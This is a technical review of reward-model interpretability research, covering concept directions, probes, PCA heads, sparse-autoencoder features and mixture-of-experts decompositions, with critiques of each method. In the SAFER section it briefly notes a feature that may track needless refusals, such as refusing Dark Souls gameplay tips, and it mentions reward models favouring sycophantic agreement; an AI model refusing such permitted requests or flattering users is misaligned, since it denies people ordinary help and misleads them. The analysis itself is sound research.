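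As a causal test, Nadaf added multiples of each concept direction to the last token's hidden state and recorded the score. In Skywork the score rose in a straight line, by 1.002 per unit for agreement and 0.711 for hedging. These slopes add little to the cosines. By default, the software adds the direction at the final layer, where a linear head has to respond with

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\alpha} = w\cdot v = \|w\|\cos(w,v)$$

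for a concept direction $v$ of length 1 and a multiple $\alpha$. All six Skywork slopes are indeed between 2.8 and 3.0 times the matching cosine.

In ArmoRM, the same ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. This is probably because the plain mean of the heads leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction, so it poorly approximates the direction ArmoRM uses on a given prompt. Rounding may also contribute, because the ArmoRM slopes are all below 0.01.

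### The cosines between ArmoRM's own heads

Comparing the heads' weight vectors would be more direct, because the vectors determine the 19 scores and don't depend on a choice of example pairs. There appears to be no published 19-by-19 table of their cosine similarities, although the weights are public and the calculation would take minutes.

The only available figures come from *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post that the automated filter of the forum LessWrong rejected. It describes the heads' weight vectors as nearly orthogonal, with an "orthogonality gap" of 0.038 for the 171 pairs of heads. However, the heads' scores on 1,600 HH-RLHF responses had an average absolute rank correlation of 0.454. The cosines between the weight vectors explained only 28% of the variation in these correlations.

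This is weak evidence because the post doesn't define the gap and discusses heads for "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", which ArmoRM doesn't have. Its claims about particular heads are therefore unreliable, though mislabeled heads would not change an average over all pairs. That average could also hide a few very similar heads, such as those for helpfulness and correctness, whose ratings match on at least 71% of their training examples.

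If the figure is roughly right, ArmoRM's heads have nearly perpendicular weight vectors but still produce correlated scores. It would also suggest that Nadaf's much higher ArmoRM cosines were computed from example pairs.

### Where in the network the preference appears

Nadaf defines the depth at which a preference forms as the first layer where the gap along $w$ reaches half its final value, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the pairs.

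| Quality | Depth, Skywork | Depth, ArmoRM | Final gap, Skywork | Final gap, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 6.4 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 9.4 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 5.2 | 0.05 |

The preference appears late in Skywork for every quality, and earlier and less consistently in ArmoRM. The models also differ in how much the parts that contribute most to the score overlap between qualities. Nadaf listed the ten parts with the largest attributions for each quality, then divided the number of parts that two lists share by the number that appear in either list. This ratio is between 0.82 and 1.00 in Skywork, where any two lists share at least nine parts, and between 0.43 and 0.67 in ArmoRM, where they share six to eight. Two random lists would share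 one or two.

Nadaf interprets both differences as signs that Skywork uses one mechanism for all qualities, while ArmoRM's multi-objective design gives it more specialized ones. But ArmoRM's 32 layers come unchanged from a single-score model, so multi-objective training can't have given them separate mechanisms for different qualities. RLHFlow, the group that released ArmoRM, lists the single-score model as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

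The differences must come from the two single-score networks, which were trained on different data, or from the vectors used to read them. Running the same analysis on FsfairX with its original head would show which. The averaged ArmoRM vector would be responsible if FsfairX resembled Skywork, and the network would be responsible if it resembled ArmoRM.

Noise may also explain part of the difference in depth. If the final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer is enough to reach half of it. This fits ArmoRM's four qualities, where a smaller average final gap always goes with a preference that seems to form earlier. Correctness has the smallest gap, the earliest depth and the largest spread. In Skywork, the depths hardly vary with the size of the gap.

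### Why attribution and patching disagree

The last MLP ranks highly by attribution more consistently than any other part. It is among the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. To test whether attribution identifies the parts that matter causally, Nadaf patched all 64 parts and compared the resulting ranking with the attribution ranking. The table shows their rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical.

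| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution assigns 5.60 points to the last MLP, far more than to any other part. Patching the first MLP has the largest effect, 30.31 points, while patching the late ones has almost none. Nadaf attributes this difference to redundancy, since later or parallel parts can make up for a missing late MLP but not for a damaged early layer.

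The experiment used only one pair of responses for each quality, as Nadaf acknowledges, so it provides little evidence of how often attribution fails. Redundancy also can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalization step and the head come after it, so no other part can compensate for a change in its output.

The near-zero effects may have a simpler explanation in the length of the responses. The patching procedure copies activations position by position, only over the positions that both sequences have, and the head reads only the last token. If the preferred response is longer than the rejected one, the copying ends before that token, so replacing the last MLP's output can't change the score, however much that MLP contributes.

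The large effects in early layers may have a similar cause. The two runs are identical over the prompt, so the patch only changes positions in the response, where the two texts contain different words. Replacing an early MLP's output there mixes information about two unrelated words at every position. An effect of 30.31 points is nearly five times the average helpfulness gap in Skywork, which suggests that the patch disrupted the model's processing of the text rather than removing a preference.

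Attribution and causal effect are different quantities, and the formula for the score doesn't guarantee that they agree. But this experiment doesn't show how much they differ in reward models. Pairs of equal length that differ in a few words would be a fairer test.

### Linear probes in MRMBench

MRMBench measures how much information about each quality a linear classifier can recover from a reward model's hidden states. Huo and colleagues freeze the model and train the classifier, called a probe, on the hidden state of the last token to predict a label such as "helpful" or "unhelpful". The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer.

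The easy version has two labels per quality, and the hard version has three. For example, the easy version groups helpfulness ratings of 0 to 2 as "unhelpful" and 3 to 4 as "helpful". Each probe trains on 9,829 to 14,735 responses, and each test set has about 1,000. The table shows percent accuracy on the easy version. The baselines are language models without reward training.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
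|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (baseline) | 77.1 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 87.6 | 78.3 |
| FsfairX | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.2 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| Skywork | 89.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
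| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

Huo and colleagues find that reward models usually beat the baselines, and conclude that the models capture human preferences effectively. They also conclude that no model does well on every quality, and suggest training for several objectives to address this.

The last row of the table is a reason to doubt most of these accuracies. An unrelated 3-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF gets the same six results as RM-Gemma-2B to within 0.2 points. UltraRM-13B also has almost the same six numbers, though five of them seem to be in the wrong columns. The paper doesn't list the share of each label in the test sets, but the most likely explanation for such close agreement between such different models is that their probes all learned to give the most common label every time.

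If so, always guessing "helpful" is 71.7% accurate, and Skywork and ArmoRM beat guessing only on harmlessness. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B also beats it on helpfulness and correctness, by only 3.0 and 1.1 points. Even the 90.8% accuracy on complexity may not be evidence of what the network represents.

A probe's accuracy can fall below the guessing rate even when the information is present. Huo and colleagues balanced the training data so that 58% of responses counted as helpful, while the share in the test set seems to be about 72%. A probe that has learned something real from the balanced data will therefore predict "unhelpful" too often on the test set. Computing the accuracy for each label separately and then averaging the two would correct for this.

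The probes may also have had too little training, since each made only one pass through its data in batches of 128, or roughly 100 small updates. On coherence, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 71.6% on the easy version but 20.6% on the hard version, which is worse than picking one of the three labels at random. It is more likely that the probe failed than that a 27-billion-parameter model has no usable information about coherence.

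Harmlessness is the only quality with a clear signal. The probe is 80.4% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, about 26 points above the apparent guessing rate, and 89.0% accurate on Skywork, the reward model built from it. Most of the decodable information about harm was therefore present before reward training, which added 8.6 points.

ArmoRM and FsfairX have identical accuracies on all six hard tasks and nearly identical ones on the easy tasks. This is expected, because the two models share layers and the probes read the hidden states, bypassing ArmoRM's heads and gate. ArmoRM's rank is therefore a result for a single-score model. The 1.5-point difference on the easy helpfulness task gives a rough idea of how large a meaningless gap can be.

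### Probe accuracy and policy quality

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's responses with those of the starting model, once for each quality.

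Probe accuracy on the hard version correlated with the policy's win rate at more than 0.8 for every quality. The correlation with a general win rate was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. Results were similar when people judged 200 of the prompts for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The ten models differ mainly in how much training data they used. More data probably improves both the hidden states and the scores, so probe accuracy and policy quality would rise together even if the policy gained nothing from information about a particular dimension. Evidence of a link between specific dimensions would require harmlessness accuracy to predict harmless policies better than, say, coherence accuracy does. The correlations may also be weaker among released models, which differ in design and kind of data as well as amount of data.

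### Distances to labeled examples

Huo and colleagues propose a second method, inference-time probing, to identify which dimensions a reward model relies on for a particular response. They group the hidden states of labeled responses, for example into harmful and harmless ones, and compute the center of each group. They then measure the distance from a new response's hidden state $h$ to each center $c_i$:

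$$d_i = \|h - c_i\|_2$$

A short distance between a response and a harmlessness center is taken as evidence that the score relies heavily on harmlessness. A response to "How to make a pipe bomb?" is close to the harmlessness centers, as it should be.

But the formula doesn't contain the reward head. If the hidden state moves at a right angle to $w$, the distances change while the score stays the same. A response at a short distance resembles the labeled examples, perhaps only in topic. The harmlessness examples come from a dataset about dangerous requests, so a question about bombs would be close to them even if harm had no effect on the score. The centers for the other five qualities come from largely the same HelpSteer responses, grouped by different labels, so they distinguish those qualities poorly.

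The distances still helped in training. Huo and colleagues skipped policy updates for responses that were far from every center. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% for standard training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

This gain probably comes from detecting unusual responses, whose scores are less reliable, rather than from identifying which dimension matters. A single center per quality can't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, yet in a further test it kept almost all of the benefit, with a win rate of 63.0% compared with 63.5% for two centers.

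### Decodable, attributed and causal

An attribute is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden state, but a decodable attribute need not affect the score. Suppose a toy hidden state has two coordinates, quality and complexity, and the reward head is $(1,0)$. A probe with weights $(0,1)$ recovers complexity perfectly, but changing complexity has no effect on the score. A language model needs information about vocabulary, topic and length to predict text, and much of it can remain in the hidden state after reward training without any role in the reward. High accuracy on MRMBench therefore shows that a head could use an attribute, but not that the model's own head does.

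Attribution goes further because it counts only what a part adds along $w$, but it still misses how the parts depend on one another. Suppose part A adds one point to the score, and a later part B adds one point only when A's contribution is missing. Attribution credits A with the whole point, although removing A would leave the score unchanged. Conversely, an early layer may add nothing along $w$ and still determine what every later layer does. Establishing a causal effect requires an intervention that leaves the rest of the network in a state that could occur with real text.

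*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward score from probes, so the preference dimensions they decode are also used in the score. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with the Bradley-Terry loss, froze them, and fitted five probes, for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, to ratings by two language models. The final score is the unweighted average of the five outputs. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 69.5% on RewardBench 2.

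When they damaged one quality of a response, the matching probe's output fell the most, so they call the dimension scores "causally faithful". The test shows that the probes respond selectively to changes in the text, but not that the original Bradley-Terry head relied on the same five qualities, because the new score no longer uses that head.

Probes can guide interventions on existing reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses linear probes to find directions for length, uncertainty and the position of an answer, and adjusts the model's activations to reduce its bias on each. The adjustments significantly reduced these biases without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. This is better evidence than probe accuracy that the score depended on those directions, or on something that varies with them. Tanwar and Atanasova test for dependence at a finer scale by switching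 off individual neurons.

*One Bias After Another* reports that simple interventions of this kind don't work well for sycophancy (favoring responses that agree with the user) or for sensitivity to the style of particular language models. One possible reason is that these biases don't lie along a single direction, in which case a table of cosines would miss them too.

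## Preference dimensions found without attribute labels

A probe can only find an attribute that someone has already named and labeled. Other methods start from comparisons in which annotators only chose the better of two responses. These methods split the preferences into dimensions, which people or language models then name. If helpfulness, safety and verbosity emerged this way, it would suggest that reward models divide preferences much as developers do. So far the dimensions only partly match developers' categories, and the methods themselves produce much of the structure.

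### Principal components as reward heads

Luo and colleagues call their approach a decomposed reward model. For each pair, they subtract the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

$$z = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$$

They did this for 550,000 pairs, including human comparisons from HH-RLHF and GPT-labeled ones from UltraFeedback. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. Hidden states with 4,096 entries yield 4,096 components, and each becomes the weight vector of a new head without further training.

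Luo and colleagues justify this with an approximate link to Bradley-Terry training. Fitting a head $w$ on frozen hidden states, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, means maximizing

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(w\cdot z)] - \lambda\|w\|^2$$

At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(1-\sigma(w\cdot z))\,z] - 2\lambda w = 0$$

For small score gaps, $1-\sigma(x) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 x$, so the condition becomes

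$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[z] - \tfrac14\,\Sigma w - 2\lambda w = 0, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$$

Luo and colleagues assume that the differences average to zero, which removes the first term, and replace $-\tfrac14$ with an unspecified constant $c$. This leaves $\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}w$, which has the form of the equation PCA solves. In that equation, $w$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying it by $\Sigma$ only rescales it.

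Because the constant is negative, the derivation doesn't link Bradley-Terry training to PCA. With $c = -\tfrac14$, the equation is $\Sigma w = -8\lambda w$, but $\Sigma$ can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is $w = 0$. This also holds without the approximation, because $\log\sigma$ is concave. If the gaps $w\cdot z$ average to zero, the average of $\log\sigma(w\cdot z)$ can't exceed $\log\sigma(0)$, which $w=0$ achieves, so Bradley-Terry training on zero-centered differences would learn nothing. Fixing the length of $w$ at 1 doesn't help, because for small gaps the best head is then the direction of least variation, PCA's last component.

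The term that the assumption removes, $\mathbb{E}[z]$, is what chosen responses have more of than rejected ones, on average. If we keep it, the solution is

$$w = 2\,(\Sigma + 8\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[z]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With a strong penalty, $w$ points along the average difference. With a weak one, training gives less weight to directions in which the pairs vary a lot, and those are the directions PCA puts first.

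Suppose two pairs have differences $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. The chosen response is ahead by 1 on the first coordinate in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry training learns a head along $(1,0)$ and orders both correctly. Most of the variation is in the second coordinate, so PCA's first component is $(0,1)$, which orders only one pair correctly.

PCA also makes little use of the annotators' choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. The choices affect the components only if the analysis subtracts the mean, which also removes the average preference. The components therefore mainly describe how two responses to the same prompt tend to differ, whichever one people preferred. PCA also leaves each component's sign undetermined, so someone has to decide which end counts as better.

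### What the components predict

Despite the flawed derivation, the first component scores slightly higher on RewardBench than a single head trained on the same data. It scores 0.735 versus 0.733 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 0.869 versus 0.862 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

This is probably because both networks were already reward models. Their earlier training had pushed preferred and rejected responses apart along one direction, so responses differ most along it. Luo and colleagues take the result as support for the link between PCA and preference learning, but PCA may just be recovering a direction that Bradley-Terry training had created. Testing the first component on a language model without reward training would help settle this.

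Later components do better on particular qualities. The table compares the 2B model's trained head with the best of the first 100 components, which are numbered from 0. The last five rows come from Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a test set in which the better response depends on a stated criterion.

| Test | Trained single head | Best component | Component number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder chat | 0.467 | 0.660 | 3 |
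| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0 and 8 |
| Reasoning | 0.759 | 0.821 | 32 |
| Humor | 0.690 | 0.964 | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 9 and 26 |
| Narrative quality | 0.662 | 0.825 | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 12 |
| Scientific rigor | 0.881 | 0.881 | 34 |

Luo and colleagues picked the best component for each row after seeing the test results, which favors the components. But luck alone can't explain the humor score. The reported fractions imply about 84 humor pairs. If all 100 heads guessed at random and each could be used with either sign, the best would get about 65% of those pairs right.

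Comparing the components with random directions is more informative. Luo and colleagues weighted 100 heads by how well each predicted five labeled examples of a quality, then tested the weighted sum. On humor, the components scored 0.975 and random directions 0.907. Across the five RPR qualities, the trained single head scored 0.714, random directions up to 0.848 and the components 0.900. Most of the gain therefore came from reweighting many heads with a few labeled examples, which would work with almost any varied set of directions. The components contributed more in the 8B model, where the corresponding scores were 0.844, 0.875 and 0.931.

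It is also unclear what the components represent. Component 9 is best for both humor and user-friendliness, so it may capture an informal tone. No component beats the trained head on safety in the 2B model. Luo and colleagues didn't examine the components one by one, and the components' names come from labeled test sets.

PCA components are at right angles whatever the data, so the angles between them don't show how preferences relate. Suppose responses vary equally and independently along $(2,1)$, which makes them more helpful, and along $(1,2)$, which makes them safer. Instead of these two directions, PCA returns $(1,1)$, which improves both qualities, and $(1,-1)$, which trades one for the other.

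Luo and colleagues also correlated the weights on the 100 components across test categories. The weights for narrative quality and humor correlated at about 0.87, while those for scientific rigor and RewardBench's chat category correlated at −0.46. Luo and colleagues suggest the negative correlation may indicate a conflict. It shows that different components predict the labels in the two categories. But the categories contain different prompts, so a more rigorous answer to a given prompt could still be the better chat answer.

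### Sparse features in preference data

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state from a few features drawn from a large set. Its encoder computes a number for each feature, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs the hidden state from the rest. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognizable thing. Unlike principal components, the features can far outnumber the entries in the hidden state and don't have to be at right angles.

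*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to describe preference datasets. It separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses to every prompt were equally polite, for example, the data couldn't show whether people value politeness. An earlier workshop abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 plain-language concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One example is a response with several paragraphs and headers. A helpfulness rating might reward that format, but no objective in HelpSteer2 or ArmoRM is named after it.

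*SparseRM* (2025) gives an example of a partial match. Of the ten features that best separate truthful from untruthful answers in one dataset, four concern whether a statement is correct. The ten include features for untrue remarks, negation and joking.

### A score built from sparse features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built autoencoder features into the reward model itself and called the result SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences. The autoencoder represents each hidden state of 4,096 entries with 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

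They then discarded the layers above the middle, kept the encoder frozen, and trained the lower layers and a linear head with the Bradley-Terry loss. The score is a weighted sum of the active features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the last token and $w_i$ its weight. GPT-4o named the features from passages that activated them. These are some of its descriptions:

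| Description | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive content | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

At least three of these features relate to safety, so the single safety objective corresponds to several narrower features. "Calculations and programming" is closer to a topic than a quality. It affects the ranking of two answers to a mathematics question only if one activates it more than the other, because equal contributions cancel. The feature names are also imprecise, since a stock offer to answer further questions activates "ethical considerations".

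Because the head is linear, we can calculate exactly what a change in one weight does. Zhang and colleagues picked a safety feature from one benchmark and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other responses hardly changed as a group. The rise follows from the formula, but the experiment is informative because it shows that the feature was active mainly in the preferred safety responses, even on a benchmark that hadn't been used to select it. However, the comparison group mixes rejected safety responses with responses to every other kind of prompt, so it could hide a change in the scores of the rejected safety responses.

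The largest SARM model scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Replacing its pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowers the score to 68.4. This drop shows that pretraining helps, but not that the features' names describe them accurately.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested SARM's feature names after retraining it on another dataset as a baseline for their own method. They used a language model to judge whether new examples matched each feature's description, then correlated its judgments with the feature's activity. The average correlation was 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a random baseline. SARM predicted 75.7% of preferences correctly, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary single head. The correlations suggest that SARM's names may not carry over well to new data, although a competing team ran the test.

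### Safety features in SAFER

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in reward models that they had trained from Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety comparisons. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature they computed a contrast score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activity in chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative contrast from 1 to 5 by their relevance to safety. The researchers used 32 features with the top rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time, and their ratings never differed by more than 2 points.

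SAFER searched for features without using labels for individual ones, but its comparisons came from safety datasets, and it used GPT-4o to keep only features about safety. It therefore shows that safety features can be found in reward models, but it can't show that safety would emerge from general preferences as a separate dimension.

The features divide safety into narrower topics, such as privacy, stereotypes, insults, hacking and refusals to help with crimes. Their descriptions don't always fit the sign of the contrast. The top-ranked feature, with a contrast of 0.59, is more active in chosen responses, yet GPT-4o describes it as content that engages in or promotes harm. Perhaps refusals activate it by naming the harm. Another feature, described as avoiding harm, is more active in rejected responses. In one example, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a move in the video game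 *Dark Souls*, so this feature may partly track needless refusals.

To test for a causal effect, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of one feature by five while the reward model scored responses. The feature is associated with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. The chosen responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 across 20 safety pairs, but only 0.02 across 20 ordinary chat pairs. In one safety pair, the chosen response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 while the rejected response's score stayed the same.

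This is better evidence than the feature's name, because the change passed through the remaining layers before it reached the score. But multiplying an inactive feature has no effect, so the chat result mostly confirms that the feature is rarely active there. The test covered only one feature and 40 pairs, and the model may never reach five times the usual activity on real text.

Shi and colleagues also used the features to select small groups of training pairs to alter or remove. Retraining on the altered data could substantially change the models' safety accuracy but barely change their chat accuracy. The features therefore identify pairs that matter for safety, at least in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

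### Experts sorted by prompt

A mixture of experts combines several scoring heads with a gate, as ArmoRM does. In the models that Wang, Mu and colleagues studied, however, the experts have no assigned attributes. The team trained a gate and a set of linear experts on plain comparisons, on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. The loss judges each expert by its own prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_k g_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_k(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

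With this loss alone, the gate gave all experts nearly equal weight and the experts scored responses similarly. The researchers therefore added three terms to the loss. One favors putting most of the weight on a few experts, another keeps all experts in use across the dataset, and a third penalizes correlation between the experts' score differences.

They tested this sparse version on Reddit comparisons from forums they had grouped into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models had five experts and were never given the categories.

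| Measure | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Top prompts in the expert's own category | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Expert's lead over the average expert in its category, in points | −0.4 | 5.6 |
| Correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy of the full model | 72.9% | 70.2% |

The sparse experts clearly specialize, but they lose about 2.7 points of accuracy. Training penalized correlation directly, so the experts' near-zero correlation is not a finding about preferences.

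The categories are topics, and the experts still correspond to topics on a broader dataset. With 20 experts, a language model's descriptions of what they handle include solving competitive mathematics problems, generating code and asking for legal advice. None of these descriptions mentions a general quality such as helpfulness, honesty or brevity. Three experts receive harmful requests, and the gate weights of two of them correlate at 0.96, so there are fewer distinct dimensions than experts.

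As in ArmoRM, the gate reads only the prompt, so an expert's gate weight shows which prompts it receives but not how it scores the responses. An expert for dangerous requests might favor tactful refusals, curt refusals or full answers, and the gate weights would look the same in each case. Wang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The experts are still useful for adapting a model to new preferences. Adjusting only the gate on 50 examples per quality from RPR raised the sparse model's accuracy by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with gains of 9.6 points for the ordinary mixture and 0.6 for ArmoRM, whose experts have names. However, ArmoRM's accuracy didn't change on five of the seven qualities, which suggests that the adjustment barely moved its gate.

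The experts whose weights increased matched the qualities only loosely. The largest increase for factual accuracy went to an expert for summarizing or extracting information, and the largest for innovativeness went to one for questions with false or absurd premises.

### Contribution instead of gate weight

In a follow-up two months later, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, proposed a measure they call Contribution-Contrast. An expert's contribution to a comparison is its gate weight times the difference between its two scores:

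$$\Delta c_k = g_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_A) - r_k(x,y_B)\big]$$

The experts' contributions add up to the gap between the final scores. Each contribution's sign shows which response it favors, and its size shows how strongly.

Suppose a gate gives expert 1 a weight of 0.8 and expert 2 a weight of 0.2:

| Expert | Gate weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.08 |
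| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.16 |

The contributions add up to −0.08, so B wins, even though expert 1 has the larger gate weight and scored A slightly higher. Gate weights alone can therefore mislead a reader about which expert decided the result, and so can score differences alone. If the weights were 0.95 and 0.05, the contributions would be +0.095 and −0.04, and A would win even though expert 2 still has by far the larger score difference.

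Wang, Mu and colleagues used one Reddit-trained model with 20 experts to compare three ways of choosing examples to represent each expert. For each method, they measured how often the expert and the full model preferred the same response, and how often removing the expert changed the model's choice.

| Examples chosen by | Expert agrees with full model | Removal changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
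| Gate weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

In examples chosen by contribution, the expert is much more likely to agree with the overall choice. This is partly arithmetic, because a large term in a sum is likely to have the same sign as the total. The removal test, which checks whether the choice changes without the expert, is harder to satisfy by construction, and choosing examples by contribution gives no advantage on it. In about 92% of these examples, the other experts would have made the same choice on their own.

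Agreement with the full model can even be a sign that the experts are not distinct. In a model trained without the three extra terms, the experts learned nearly identical directions. They agreed with the full model 99.8% of the time, and removing one expert changed 0.02% of choices.

The advantage in agreement also depends on training. The model in the table was trained to have sparse and varied contributions. In a model trained to have sparse gate weights instead, agreement was 64.5% for examples chosen by contribution and 57.6% for those chosen by gate weight.

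Contribution does produce descriptions of how experts score responses. One Reddit expert scores "blunt, sardonic humor" above polite replies, and another gives higher scores to legal answers that cite statutes. On the broader dataset, one expert scores long conversational answers above concise ones, which resembles verbosity. Another rewards correcting false premises, which resembles truthfulness. A third scores detailed explanations above refusals, which bears on both helpfulness and safety. Three of the 20 experts have the same description, rewarding answers that follow format instructions exactly, and several others concern step-by-step answers. The descriptions partly match the objectives developers name, but they also reflect topics and formats.

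### Many decompositions of the same score

Comparisons constrain a model's total score, and the same total can be split in many ways. Suppose training has settled on the direction $(3,3)$ for the total. All of these pairs of heads add up to it:

| Two heads | Cosine |
|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ | 0.8 |
| $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ | 0 |
| $(4,-1)$ and $(-1,4)$ | −0.47 |

Nadaf's software would label the pairs "aligned", "orthogonal" and "in-conflict", even though they all give a response the same total score. More comparisons wouldn't show which pair to choose, so the choice depends on an added rule. PCA keeps the dimensions at right angles, sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, and the sparse mixture penalizes correlation between experts. The relations between dimensions found this way are therefore poor evidence about whether helpfulness and safety conflict inside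 a reward model.

A gate that varies with the prompt narrows the options, but the training settings still matter a great deal. When Wang, Mu and colleagues doubled the weight of the sparsity term in the Reddit experiments, accuracy barely changed, from 70.7% to 70.1%. But agreement between the experts and the full model fell from 93.4% to 62.3%, and the share of choices that changed when an expert was removed fell from 7.9% to 0.03%. So two models can predict preferences about equally well with very different experts. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

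Nobody knows the true structure of the preferences in these datasets, so the discovered dimensions can't be checked against it. Wang, Mu and colleagues state that their measures can't prove that an expert's description is complete or the only possible one. The Reddit forum categories did allow a check, but only for topics. To run a comparable test for qualities, researchers could train on overall preferences between responses that also have separate helpfulness and safety labels, then check whether the discovered dimensions match those labels, which would be withheld until the end.

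Comparisons don't record some distinctions between annotators' preferences. Suppose annotators split evenly between a detailed answer and a cautious one. Half of them may firmly value detail and half caution, or all of them may find neither answer better and choose at random because they must pick one. If each person casts one anonymous vote, both cases produce the same data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no estimator can recover such distinctions from anonymous two-way choices. Letting annotators decline to choose would reveal how often they have no strict preference.

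## Experiments that train one reward model on several objectives

Two groups of researchers have trained reward models on several objectives at once and compared them with models trained on fewer. Researchers who study finished models can't make this comparison because they don't choose what the models learn from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that learning overall preference and learning separate attributes each improved the other. In June 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova found that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other, and traced the interference to particular neurons.

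### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models from six language models: three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they trained a helpful model on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a harmless model on the harmlessness comparisons, and a mixed model on both. Anthropic had collected the two sets of comparisons in separate conversations. Training each combination with three random seeds gave 54 reward models. Each has a single head, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss updated all its weights. The table shows each model's percent accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on.

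| Language model | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
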